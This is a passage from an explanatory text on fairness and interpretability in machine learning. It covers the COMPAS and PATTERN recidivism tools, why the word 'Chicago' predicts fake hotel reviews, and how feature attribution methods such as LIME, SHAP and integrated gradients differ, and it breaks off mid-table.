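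ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* addresses Northpointe's objection that counting medium scores as predictions of reoffending had inflated the false positive rates. ProPublica replied that counting only high scores made the disparity worse, because among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to receive a high score. This is a good answer, since it shows that the disparity doesn't depend on the choice of cut-off. Northpointe also criticized the regression. ProPublica replied that it was looking for a link between race and high scores, and that age, sex, criminal history and even later offending could not explain the link it found, though a factor it had not measured might.

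Northpointe also accused ProPublica of ignoring that Black and white defendants reoffend at different rates. ProPublica pointed to its likelihood ratios, which measure how many times more common a higher score is among people who reoffend than among people who don't. The ratio was 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. ProPublica concluded that white defendants with higher scores are more likely to reoffend than Black defendants with higher scores.

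Its own table contradicts this. A likelihood ratio is the factor by which a score multiplies the starting odds of reoffending, and those odds differed by race. For Black defendants they were 1.06 to 1, and multiplying by 1.61 gives 1.7 to 1, or 63%. For white defendants they were 0.65 to 1, and multiplying by 2.23 gives 1.45 to 1, or 59%. The ratios do show that a higher score was weaker evidence of reoffending for Black defendants than for white defendants, which is a fair but more limited criticism.

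### Why unequal error rates do not show that a score uses race

A score is calibrated across groups if people with the same score reoffend at the same rate in each group. When the groups' overall rates differ, no imperfect score can satisfy this kind of standard and also have equal error rates. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, s the share of reoffenders the score flags, and v the share of flagged people who reoffend. Then

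false positive rate = s × p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v

If s and v are both 60% in each group, the Broward reoffending rates of 51% and 39% produce false positive rates of 42% and 26%.

A rule that doesn't use race can also have unequal error rates. When Rudin and colleagues applied the rule "flag everyone aged 24 or under" to the Broward data, the false positive rate was about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white ones, because the Black defendants were younger. The gap for COMPAS is about twice as large, but the same researchers report an equally large gap for a simple model that uses age and the number of prior offences. So the false positive rates that made COMPAS famous are about what one would expect from a score based on age and criminal record.

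Rudin and colleagues also argue that ProPublica's two analyses conflict. The regression controls for age, which suggests that scoring young people higher is acceptable, while the comparison of false positive rates counts a gap that comes from age as evidence of bias. The analyses do conflict if both are meant to measure the same kind of unfairness. But someone could accept age as a reasonable predictor and still object that false positives fall mostly on one group, since a false positive harms a person who would not have reoffended whether the error came from age or race.

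The lack of a question about race also doesn't show that COMPAS is fair. The postcode rule in the hypothetical town didn't use race either, yet it flagged far more As than Bs. The COMPAS questionnaire includes a question about how hard it is to find a job above the minimum wage, which Rudin and colleagues call a proxy for socioeconomic status. They also suggest that if the score gives little weight to past crimes, it may give more to answers like this one. Because the label is a new arrest, label bias can affect both the score and the figures used to check it.

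### Simple rules, human guesses and the range of possible models

*The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, January 2018) found that COMPAS predicts about as well as a rule that uses only age and number of past convictions. Dressel and Farid also gave people in an online survey short descriptions of defendants and asked who would reoffend. The pooled guesses were about as accurate as COMPAS. Showing some participants the defendant's race made little difference to accuracy. Black defendants had a higher false positive rate than white defendants whether or not race was shown, presumably because the descriptions still gave age and criminal record.

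The developer objected that the researchers had probably built and tested the two-input rule on the same data, which can make a model look more accurate than it is. That problem is serious for a model with hundreds of adjustable numbers, but less so here, because a linear rule with two inputs has only three and there were thousands of cases. The company also took the similar accuracy as confirmation that COMPAS works. COMPAS may well work as intended, but if two facts from the court file predict equally well, its long questionnaire adds little to the prediction. As part of a broader case for models that anyone can read, Rudin and colleagues cite a published rule that a reader can check for race in a few seconds. It predicts an arrest for three groups: men aged 19 or 20, people aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three.

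Since several models can be equally good, a more careful way to ask about race is to compare the models that approximate COMPAS well. Aaron Fisher, Cynthia Rudin and Francesca Dominici consider every such model and look for the ones that depend on race the most and the least. This approach, called model class reliance, gives a range, whereas a single regression would give one number. One way to measure a model's reliance on a feature is to shuffle that feature's values among people and see how much the model's error grows.

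The invented age score illustrates this. Suppose the two groups are the same size. The true rule and the analyst's regression both fit the data perfectly. Shuffling group membership leaves the true rule's error at 0. In the regression, it assigns about half of the people to the wrong group and puts each of their scores off by 3, so the average error rises from 0 to 1.5. The range therefore runs from 0 to at least 1.5, and the analyst would have to report that the scores are compatible with no reliance on group.

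The range depends on which models the analyst considers. If every model had to use a straight line for age, only the regression would fit perfectly, and the true rule would be excluded. Even a range that stays above zero would not prove that COMPAS uses race, because race could be standing in for questionnaire answers that outsiders don't have.

### The federal prison tool, whose formula is public

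PATTERN, the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs, requires none of this guesswork because its scoring guide is public. The US Federal Bureau of Prisons has used the tool since January 2020 under the First Step Act. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) reprints the guide for four versions of the tool, which predict any reoffending and violent reoffending separately for men and women.

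A 28-year-old man with a high school diploma, a moderate criminal record (4 to 6 points on the scale that federal courts use) and no drug problem, violence or misconduct in prison gets 28 points for his age and 16 for his record. He loses 2 for the diploma and 6 for having no drug problem, for a total of 36, which is low risk. If his record were one step worse, he would have 44 points, which is medium risk. The risk category affects how soon eligible prisoners get out. They can all earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days they take part in approved programmes, and those who stay at minimum or low risk can earn 5 more.

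Race is not an item in PATTERN's guide, so the tool cannot rely on it directly, but its ratings still differ widely by race. According to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Federal Prisoner Statistics Collected Under the First Step Act, 2025* (2026), 59% of Black prisoners and 58% of American Indian and Alaska Native prisoners were rated medium or high risk at the end of 2024, compared with 35% of white prisoners and 23% of Asian and Pacific Islander prisoners.

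The source of such differences is fairly easy to see in the scoring guide. Among men, age can add up to 35 points and criminal history up to 40, far more than any other factor. The National Institute of Justice studied 40,293 people released in the year to September 2019 and calculated the scores they would have had. Of the Black men, 12% were over 50 and 12% were in the lowest category of criminal history, compared with 29% and 33% of the white men.

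The review also found a problem that these differences do not explain. Among men with the same PATTERN score, Black men were 6.6 percentage points less likely than white men to be rearrested or returned to custody within three years, so the tool overstated their risk relative to that of white men. By the same comparison, it overstated the risk of Hispanic men by 4.3 points and Asian men by 9.3, but understated the risk of Native American men by 12.5. The version that predicts violence understated the risk of Black men by 4.9 points.

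False positive rates would give a different picture of which groups have a problem:

| General tool | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, men | 19% | 41% |
| False positive rate, women | 11% | 13% |
| Difference in reoffending from white men with the same score | – | 6.6 points lower |
| Difference in reoffending from white women with the same score | – | 7.9 points lower |

At the same score, PATTERN overstates risk more for Black women than for Black men. The institute calls this kind of mismatch a form of racial bias and its leading concern about the tool. Comparing only false positive rates would miss it, because those rates are almost the same for Black and white women.

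Adding race to the formula, or using different cut-offs for different groups, could remove the mismatch, but the classifications would then depend directly on race. In 2022 the attorney general instead changed the cut-offs for everyone, which reduced the racial differences in classification. Since 2023 the Bureau of Prisons has been working with the University of California, Berkeley, to collect data on new convictions, so that a later version might predict those instead of arrests. That might help if part of the mismatch comes from arrests that don't lead to convictions, but when the review appeared in August 2024, the bureau did not know when it would have the data.

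## Why does the word "Chicago" mark a hotel review as fake?

Anyone with the data can train a simple fake-review detector and read its weights, whereas outsiders had to guess at the formula behind COMPAS. "Chicago" has one of the largest weights toward "fake", so such a model clearly relies on the word. It is unclear why the word predicts that a review is fake, or whether it would still do so for reviews the researchers didn't collect.

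### Where the reviews came from

Ott and colleagues started with all 6,977 TripAdvisor reviews of the 20 most-reviewed Chicago hotels. They kept five-star reviews in English of at least 150 characters, and dropped reviews by first-time posters, since new accounts are more likely to be fake. From the remaining 2,124, they picked 20 per hotel, similar in length to the invented reviews.

The invented reviews came from 400 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each worker saw a hotel's name and website and had up to 30 minutes to write one review for a dollar. The researchers asked them to imagine that they worked in the hotel's marketing department and that their boss wanted a realistic, flattering fake customer review. They also warned the workers that they would reject poor work, such as a review of the wrong hotel.

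These 800 reviews are all positive. In 2013 Ott and two of the original team added 800 negative ones. According to *Deception detection in text and its relation to the cultural dimension* (2021), crowd workers again invented half of them, and the other half are one- and two-star reviews from various websites. Later papers tend to describe all 800 genuine reviews in the combined set as coming from TripAdvisor. Researchers still use the full set of 1,600. For example, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalyses human judgements of these reviews from an experiment published in 2019.

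People are bad at spotting fake reviews. Three students who read 160 of the positive reviews got 62%, 57% and 53% right, and Ott and colleagues could not rule out guessing for two of them. The students' most common mistake was to take fake reviews for real ones. One student called fewer than 12% of the reviews fake, although half were. The best model in the same paper was 89.8% accurate. The researchers always tested it on hotels whose reviews it had not seen in training, but those hotels were also in Chicago.

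### The word in the models

Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, trained two models on 80% of the full set and tested them on the rest. A linear model, which adds up a weight for each word, was 86.3% accurate, and BERT was 90.9% accurate.

To explain the linear model's predictions, the researchers coloured the ten words with the largest weights in each review. Red words counted towards "deceptive" and green ones towards "genuine", with darker shades for larger weights. One fake review in the paper begins "You made Chicago a wonderful stay!" Its red words are "ask", "back", "be", "Chicago", "I", "my" and "will", and its green words are "on", "that" and "very".

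These highlights are faithful in the sense that they show the weights the model adds up. Deleting "Chicago" from the review moves the score towards "genuine", so this is a case of direct reliance. BERT has no single weight for each word, so its highlights need a further method, such as LIME, a post hoc technique that the next section explains.

"Chicago" also ranks first among the signs of a fake review in Ott and colleagues' best model, followed by "my" and "hotel". "Luxury", "vacation" and "husband" are further down the list. Signs of a genuine review include "location", "floor", "bathroom", "small" and the dollar sign.

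### An artefact, or a sign of not having been there

The word may be an artefact of how the researchers gathered the reviews. A guest posting on a hotel's TripAdvisor page has little need to name the city, because the page already gives it. A crowd worker was typing into a form on another site, had just read the hotel's name, and could lose the dollar if the review seemed to be about the wrong hotel. Those conditions would give even an honest writer reason to write out "the James Chicago Hotel". The two groups also differed in experience, because the filter on new accounts left only TripAdvisor reviewers who had reviewed something before. If this is the whole explanation, "Chicago" is a spurious feature, much like the hospital tag on an X-ray.

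Lai and colleagues suggest instead that people who imagine a stay name the city because they have no specific places to mention. Someone who stayed at the hotel can complain about the bathroom or describe the walk to the river. Ott and colleagues relate the words typical of genuine reviews to psychological research in which liars had trouble producing spatial detail.

Qu, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, trained ten linear classifiers on overlapping parts of the data and kept the words that were among the strongest predictors in all ten. Among these words, "Chicago" and "Millennium" (a park, but also a hotel brand) marked a review as fake, while "Michigan", "river" and "street" marked it as genuine. This fits the idea that real guests know the area around the hotel, while people writing fake reviews know the city only in general terms. The task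 form alone seems unlikely to explain why words like "street" and "river" appeared more in the genuine reviews.

It remains unclear, though, why "Chicago" marks a review as fake. In the model of Ott and colleagues, "hotel" counts towards fake but the pair "the hotel" counts towards genuine. This could happen if fake reviewers wrote the hotel's name in full and guests just wrote "the hotel". Qu and colleagues similarly propose that fake reviews reinforce the brand by giving the full name, including the city. But the crowd workers were told to imagine themselves in a marketing department, so they could have advertised the name because of those instructions.

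The two explanations also overlap. Someone a hotel actually pays to write fake reviews may know little more about it than its name and website, and really is writing for its marketing department. Some of what looks like an artefact of the experiment may therefore also occur in fake reviews outside the experiment. How much depends on how closely the dollar task resembles real paid review writing, which we cannot tell from the dataset.

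*Why is “Problems” Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (Qu, Arguello and Wang, 2024) describes other words that seem to predict the wrong label but have a sensible explanation. In reviews of car products, "fit" predicts a negative review. Buyers expect a part to fit, so they mostly mention it when the part doesn't. The paper separates such cases from anomalies in the training data by checking whether the word still predicts the label on test data. That check catches a word that predicts by chance in a small sample, but it misses an artefact of how the reviews were collected, because the test reviews share it. "Chicago" passes the check easily but could still be an artefact of collection.

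### What happens in other cities

A better test is to take the model somewhere else. Qu, Guo and Wang used a second dataset of 240 genuine and 240 invented reviews of hotels in Houston, New York and Los Angeles. They measured performance mainly by F1, which combines the share of flagged reviews that really are fake (precision, P) with the share of fakes that the model flags (recall, R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

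A model that used only words had an F1 of 0.88 on Chicago reviews. When the researchers trained it on Chicago reviews and tested it on reviews from the other three cities, its F1 fell to 0.70. That is only slightly better than the 0.67 a model would score by calling every review in this balanced set fake.

The published precision and recall imply that the model missed 97 of the 240 fakes but wrongly flagged only 28 of the 240 genuine reviews. We would expect this imbalance if the model relied on the word "Chicago" to detect fakes and the word was missing. Suppose that 60% of the invented Chicago reviews name the city and 20% of the genuine ones do. The word is then missing from 80% of the genuine reviews but only 40% of the fakes, so the model learns to treat its absence as evidence that a review is genuine. Almost every review of a Houston hotel lacks the word, so the model leans towards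 "genuine" even for fakes.

These percentages are invented, and the paper did not measure how much of the fall came from "Chicago" alone. Other local words, such as "Michigan", also stop being useful in Houston.

When Qu and colleagues trained a classifier on the three other cities, those cities' names, rather than "Chicago", were among its strongest signs of a fake, so the cue is not specific to Chicago or its 20 hotels. But crowd workers also invented the fakes in this second dataset, and if paying them to imagine a hotel stay makes them name the city, it would do so in Houston as well. The test therefore cannot show whether naming the city is a sign of lying or a side effect of commissioning fakes this way.

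### Turning words into patterns

If the useful signal is a habit rather than a word, a model that measures the habit should generalize better. To describe the habits, Qu and colleagues asked four language models (GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Nova Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash) what patterns might explain the 30 most stable words. This produced nine conjectures. The conjecture for "Chicago", "hotel" and "Millennium" was that fake reviews often use generic terms and prominent place or brand names. Others were that genuine reviews mention prices and booking sites, and that fake ones mention family roles to make a story plausible.

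The researchers then needed a number for how well a review matches each pattern. They gave another language model, Gemma-7b, the instruction to write a hotel review with the pattern in question, and computed the probability that it would produce exactly the review at hand:

P(r | p) = P(w₁ | p) × P(w₂ | p, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | p, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Here p is the instruction and w₁ to wₙ are the words of the review r. A review that fits the pattern should be more probable after that instruction than one that does not. Classifiers trained on Chicago reviews gave these results on the other three cities (the counts follow from the published precision and recall):

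| Features | Fakes caught, of 240 | Genuine reviews flagged, of 240 | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 143 | 28 | 74.0% | 0.70 |
| Patterns | 206 | 102 | 71.7% | 0.75 |
| Words and patterns | 160 | 26 | 77.9% | 0.75 |

Qu and colleagues conclude that the patterns transfer better than the words. The patterns do have a higher F1, but on their own they classified fewer reviews correctly than the words did. They caught 63 more fakes but wrongly flagged 74 more genuine reviews, a false positive rate of 43% against 12%. The last row is better evidence for the patterns, since adding them to the words produced a real but modest gain, catching 17 more fakes and flagging slightly fewer genuine reviews.

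The gain also may not come from the patterns as described. Whatever the instruction, the probability of a whole review depends heavily on its length and on how predictable its prose is, so these properties affect all nine numbers, and fakes may be more predictable. Scoring the reviews with nine irrelevant instructions would have been a useful comparison, but the paper doesn't include it.

In a separate test, the four language models classified the Chicago reviews themselves, with and without the conjectures in the prompt. The conjectures raised accuracy by 2 to 5 percentage points, for example from 66.9% to 69.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Some improvement was likely, because the 30 words came from the same reviews. But patterns that Haiku proposed from general knowledge, without the words, lowered its accuracy to 59.9%, and patterns it drew from 60 sample reviews gave 62.7%. The odd-looking words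 evidently carried information that these models could not easily supply themselves or find in a few dozen examples. None of the models came near the accuracy of the simple word-counting classifier.

### What readers made of the highlights

Several experiments have used these reviews to test whether highlights help people. Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, had groups of 80 crowd workers judge 20 reviews each, with different kinds of help from a linear model that was 87% accurate.

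| Help from the model | Human accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 51.1% |
| Its prediction | 61.9% |
| Its prediction and highlighted words | 72.5% |
| Its prediction and a statement that it is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Highlighting words without showing the model's prediction helped participants only slightly. The highlights were all in one colour to avoid revealing the prediction, so a reader could see that "Chicago" mattered but not whether it suggested a fake or a genuine review. Even the slight benefit may have come from the three practice reviews. One participant had noticed many highlighted uses of "my" in a deceptive practice review and looked for the same pattern in later reviews.

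The highlights improved accuracy more when they accompanied a prediction, but partly because they made people defer to the model. Participants who saw the prediction with the real highlights followed the model 78.7% of the time. Those who saw it with randomly highlighted words followed the model 73.4% of the time, still significantly more often than people who saw the prediction alone. Since the model was much better at the task than the participants, deferring to it raised their accuracy whether or not they understood the highlighted words.

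A year later, Lai and colleagues tried teaching people first. In one experiment, participants read a list of rules (for example, that fake reviews dwell on things outside the hotel), worked through ten examples with coloured highlights, or did both. They then judged 20 reviews without help. Participants were about 60% accurate whichever tutorial they had. This was higher than with no training, but the difference was statistically significant only for the rules alone and for randomly chosen examples.

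In a second experiment, all participants had a tutorial, and some also saw highlighted words while judging. One-colour highlights made no significant difference, but red and green ones raised accuracy above 70%. Lai and colleagues take this as a sign that people can do well while keeping more control over the decision. But participants may have inferred the model's prediction from the colours. Someone who sees seven red words and three green ones can do this without knowing why the words matter. Adding the prediction itself to the red and green highlights brought no significant further gain, as one would expect if participants had already inferred it.

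In a third experiment, people did better with highlights from the linear model than with either kind of highlight from BERT, even though BERT was the more accurate model.

Interviews give a better idea of how readers reasoned. Lai and colleagues had 16 engineering students think aloud as they judged reviews. All 12 who had studied highlighted examples were confused about why the words counted as they did, and 7 of them fell back on memorising words or matching patterns. One recited, "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive". Another, who had never seen the written rules, worked out one of them unaided, rejecting a review because it offered nothing specific.

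All eight people whom Qu, Guo and Wang interviewed were confused by highlights alone, and they made up reasons that differed from person to person. When each highlighted word came with its conjectured pattern, all eight began to reason about the patterns, and most accepted some and rejected others based on their own ideas of how liars write.

Eight people are too few to show that anyone judges better as a result. For that, the paper cites an online experiment with 220 participants, published by Qu, Arguello and Wang in 2025. People who had gone through the conjectured patterns were significantly better at spotting fakes without a model's help than people who had seen only the predictive words. This shows that the patterns are useful to people, but not that they explain the model correctly. Qu and colleagues treat them as hypotheses about the reviews, and a linear model that adds up word weights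 has no separate quantity for name-dropping.

People also made up explanations for randomly highlighted words in an experiment by Schuff and colleagues, which Qu, Arguello and Wang cite. Whether a highlighted word makes sense to a reader is therefore poor evidence about where its predictive power comes from.

The weight on "Chicago" depends only on how often the word occurs in fake and genuine reviews, so the red highlight doesn't show why impostors use it. They may name the city because they have nothing better to describe, or because a task form prompted them to copy out the hotel's name. The word may reflect a real pattern, so dismissing it as noise could be a mistake. But a reader who memorises it as a sign of a fake will go wrong in New York, where, as Lai and colleagues point out, a guest who mentions Chicago may be making a specific comparison. Testing the two explanations would require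 fake reviews that hotels had actually bought and genuine reviews from the same website.

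## What does a feature attribution measure, and what can it miss?

Models like BERT have no single weight for each word, so researchers have invented several methods to calculate a number for each feature from the model's behaviour. These methods measure different things. Even two versions of the same method can give different numbers for race, for the same model and person, without an error in either. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys the field and concludes that no method is free of assumptions, because each requires a choice, such as what it means for a feature to be absent.

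### Coefficients

In a linear model, the weights w₁, w₂ and so on can themselves serve as the explanation:

f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

The weight wⱼ is the change in the output when feature j rises by one unit and everything else stays fixed. A nonzero weight therefore means the model relies directly on feature j. The size of the weight depends on the feature's units, so age in months has a twelfth of the weight of age in years.

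To explain one person's score, analysts usually compare the person with the average:

contribution of feature j = wⱼ × (xⱼ − average of xⱼ)

Suppose a model adds half a point for each past arrest and the average defendant has two. A defendant with four arrests gets a contribution of +1. A defendant with two gets a contribution of zero, although one more arrest would still raise their score by half a point. So even in the simplest case, a zero does not show that the model ignores a feature.

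This holds only for the model's own weights, not for those of a regression that imitates a secret model, as ProPublica's did with COMPAS.

### Permutation importance

Permutation importance, the shuffling test used earlier on the invented age score, works for any model. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, express the result as a ratio:

model reliance = average loss after shuffling / average loss before

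A ratio of 1 means that shuffling the feature left the loss unchanged, and a ratio of 2 means that it doubled the loss. The ratio describes the whole dataset, not one person, and it doesn't show whether the feature pushes scores up or down.

Measured reliance also depends on the choice of loss. In the earlier two-feature model, whose prediction always matches the spurious feature, shuffling that feature raises the error rate from 10% to 50%, a ratio of 5. Shuffling the core feature leaves the error rate at 10%, a ratio of 1, which looks like no reliance. But the core feature does change the model's confidence. With log loss, which penalises misplaced confidence, its ratio is about 1.65. Anyone who acts on the model's probabilities, and not just its yes-or-no predictions, would want the log-loss ratio.

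### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains one prediction at a time by building a simple imitation of the model around it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* For a hotel review, it works like this:

1. Make many copies of the review, each with a random set of words deleted.
2. Run the model on every copy and record the outputs.
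3. Give each copy z a weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original review and σ controls how fast the weight falls with distance.
4. Fit a linear model g, using at most K words, that makes the sum of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² as small as possible.

The coefficients of g are the explanation. They show which words' presence moves the output among texts similar to this one.

Ribeiro and colleagues explained the predictions of a model that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. One explanation listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re" among the important words. "Posting" comes from the message headers. It appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The explanation made this spurious feature obvious to readers who could recognize header text, while the held-out accuracy had concealed it.

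If the model is strongly non-linear even close to the original text, no linear g will imitate it well. The researchers suggest measuring the fit and showing it to the user. A word outside the best K gets no coefficient even if the model uses it. The simplified features may also be unable to express what the model responds to. For example, a model that labels sepia photographs "retro" responds to the tint of the whole image, so switching patches of it on and off won't explain the label.

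### Shapley values

Suppose a model outputs 1 if a review contains "Chicago" or "husband", and 0 otherwise. In a review with both words, deleting either one alone doesn't change the output, so a test that removes one word at a time would assign both zero importance. LIME does better because it also deletes them together. If the four versions of the review are weighted equally, the best linear fit gives each word 0.5. But the fit also has a constant of 0.25, so it predicts 1.25 for the original review, where the model's output is 1.

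Shapley values, which come from a 1953 paper on dividing the winnings of a cooperative game, always add up correctly. Start with no features known, reveal them one at a time, and note how much the expected output changes at each step. The order matters, so average over all possible orders. With d features, this gives

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out j, and v(S) is the output one expects when only the features in S are known. In the example, whichever word comes first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.5, and the total is 1.

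Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, named their version SHAP. They proved that, among explanations that add up one number per feature, only Shapley values have all three of the following properties. The numbers plus a starting value equal the model's output, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's number never falls if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much to the output as before, whichever other features are present.

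The sum covers 2ᵈ sets of features, or more than a billion when there are d = 30 features, so software estimates it from a sample. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP does this with a weighted regression much like LIME's, using the one set of weights that produces Shapley values. By default, SHAP runs the model an extra 500 times for each explanation and LIME an extra 5,000, according to Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026) in *Rule of Thumb*. This is expensive when each run is a paid call to a large language model.

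### Integrated gradients

A neural network's gradient is the rate at which its output changes as each input changes slightly. It takes little computation, but it works badly as an attribution when the output has levelled off. Suppose the output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only reason the output isn't 0.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, therefore add up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x:

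IGⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xⱼ dα

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second half, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full change in the output. In general, integrated gradients sum to the difference between the outputs for x and the baseline.

The user chooses the baseline, often a black image or, for text, a vector of zeros, and this choice affects what the method can detect. With a black baseline, xⱼ − x′ⱼ is zero for every black pixel, so the black parts of a hospital tag on an X-ray get no attribution, no matter how much the model depends on them.

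Integrated gradients and Shapley values can differ even with the same baseline. For a model that outputs the smaller of its two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and inputs of (1, 3), integrated gradients assign the whole output to the first input, which limits it. Shapley values assign half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the choice between the two answers is somewhat subjective.

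| Method | What the number gives |
|---|---|
| Coefficient | Change in the output per unit of the feature, with the others fixed |
| Permutation importance | How much worse the model predicts a whole dataset when the feature is scrambled |
| LIME | The feature's weight in a simple imitation of the model near this case |
| SHAP | The feature's share of the gap between this output and the average output |
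| Integrated gradients | The feature's share of the gap between this output and the output for a chosen baseline |

### One model, two answers about race

The Shapley formula does not specify how to compute v(S), the expected output when some features are unknown. Suppose a model outputs z, which is 1 for people in the north of a town and 0 for people in the south. The data also record race, a, as 1 or 0, but the model ignores it. Half the people have z = 1, half have a = 1, and the two agree for 90% of people. We want to explain the output for someone with z = 1 and a = 1.

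One option is to fill in the unknown features with values from randomly chosen people, which breaks the correlation between race and neighbourhood and gives marginal (or interventional) Shapley values. The other is to use values from people who share the known features, which keeps the correlation and gives conditional (or observational) Shapley values.

| What is known | Expected output, correlation broken | Expected output, correlation kept |
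|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Neighbourhood only | 1 | 1 |
| Race only | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The difference comes from the third row. Among people with a = 1, 90% live in the north, so learning that someone has a = 1 raises the expected output to 0.9 if we keep the correlation between race and region. With two features, there are two orders to average over.

Correlation broken:

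race = ½(0.5 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0

neighbourhood = ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0.5

Correlation kept:

race = ½(0.9 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.2

neighbourhood = ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.9) = 0.3

Both pairs sum to 0.5, which is the gap between this person's output and the average.

The argument for breaking the correlation is that an explanation of a model should describe the model. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, point out that the inputs mechanically cause the output, whatever the causal links between race and housing in the world. Setting one input by hand does not change the others, so the others should be drawn from their ordinary distribution. In their example, which is like this one except that the two features always agree, the conditional method gives the unused feature an attribution of 0.25, which they consider a flaw.

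Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between marginal and conditional values should depend on the purpose. Like Janzing and colleagues, they favor marginal values when a rejected loan applicant wants to know what to change. In their test on a model of loan defaults, setting the features with the highest marginal values to their averages lowered the predicted risk much faster than setting those with the highest conditional values to theirs. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model, setting a feature to its average lowers the output by exactly the feature's marginal value.

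They also give an example in favor of explanations that account for correlations between features. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. When they included body mass index in the explanation anyway, it received some of the attribution because it correlates with features the model does use. They suggest that the same approach could reveal when a model implicitly depends on a sensitive feature its designers excluded, though they add that simply checking correlations could also find the proxies.

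*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls this disagreement the indirect influence debate and finds serious difficulties on both sides. Conditional values require another model of how all the features vary together. Marginal values require running the original model on combinations of features that may never occur, such as a very low weight with a very high body mass index, and training did not constrain the model's output on such combinations.

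Someone who sees attributions of 0 for race and 0.5 for neighbourhood will conclude that the model does not use race. They are right that it does not use race directly, since correcting a wrong entry for race would leave the score unchanged. But 90% of one racial group and 10% of the other get a score of 1, a difference they may miss if they also conclude that race has nothing to do with the scores.

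Someone who sees 0.2 and 0.3 will notice the connection with race but may well think, wrongly, that the model reads the race column, and ask the developer to delete it, which would change nothing. The 0.2 for race also doesn't prove that neighbourhood is an improper proxy, because any other input equally correlated with race would give race the same value.

Conditional values also make it hard to tell different models apart. If the model output race and ignored neighbourhood, this person's values would be 0.3 for race and 0.2 for neighbourhood, the reverse of the first model's values. If race and neighbourhood always agreed, both models would give 0.25 for each feature. Two people with the same output can also get different values. Someone with z = 1 and a = 0 also gets an output of 1, but their conditional values are −0.2 for race and 0.7 for neighbourhood.

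A chart labeled "SHAP" may show either kind of value. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values in a way that keeps the correlations between features, but approximated them by assuming the features are independent, which removes those correlations. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) reports that this marginal version is more widely used. So in most published SHAP charts, a low value for race is evidence only about whether the model relies on race directly.

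*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third option, which uses causal assumptions to split a feature's contribution into a direct and an indirect part. In the example, race gets 0.2, all of it indirect, if race affects where people live, but 0 if race and neighbourhood are correlated only because both depend on where a person's parents lived. The data are the same in both cases, so the causal assumption needs to be justified on other grounds.

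A more recent method, from Rawal and colleagues, does not alter inputs. It measures how much knowing a feature helps to predict the model's output, which is similar to keeping the correlation. It needs only past outputs and can include features that the model never received. They applied it to GPT-4.1-nano screening résumés for an IT job, with race, gender and political orientation as added features, and found that all three had negligible importance. They also tested it on a diabetes model, after altering the data so that age did not correlate with diabetes. Their method gave age almost no importance, which they present as an advantage, while SHAP and LIME gave it some. Giving age some importance would be a mistake in a study of diabetes, but not necessarily in a study of the model, which could still have been using age in combination with other features.

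Correlated features cause a further problem when developers retrain a model. If race and neighbourhood predict the label equally well, one training run may produce a model that uses race and the next a model that uses neighbourhood. A ranking that is faithful to each model will put race first for one and second for the other, so a ranking that stays the same must either be wrong about one of the models or declare a tie. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of the general result that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are collinear.

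### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether attributions can show how a model's output would change if a feature changed. Their results cover every method that is both complete and linear, including marginal SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions sum to the model's output minus the model's average output on some baseline data. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function.

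Suppose, for example, that a model uses only age, that ages in the baseline data are spread evenly from 20 to 60, and that the defendant is 40. By completeness, the attribution for age must equal the score at 40 minus the average score.

| How the score depends on age | Score at 40 | Average score | Attribution | Effect of being a few years older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily from 0 at age 20 to 1 at age 60 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Score rises |
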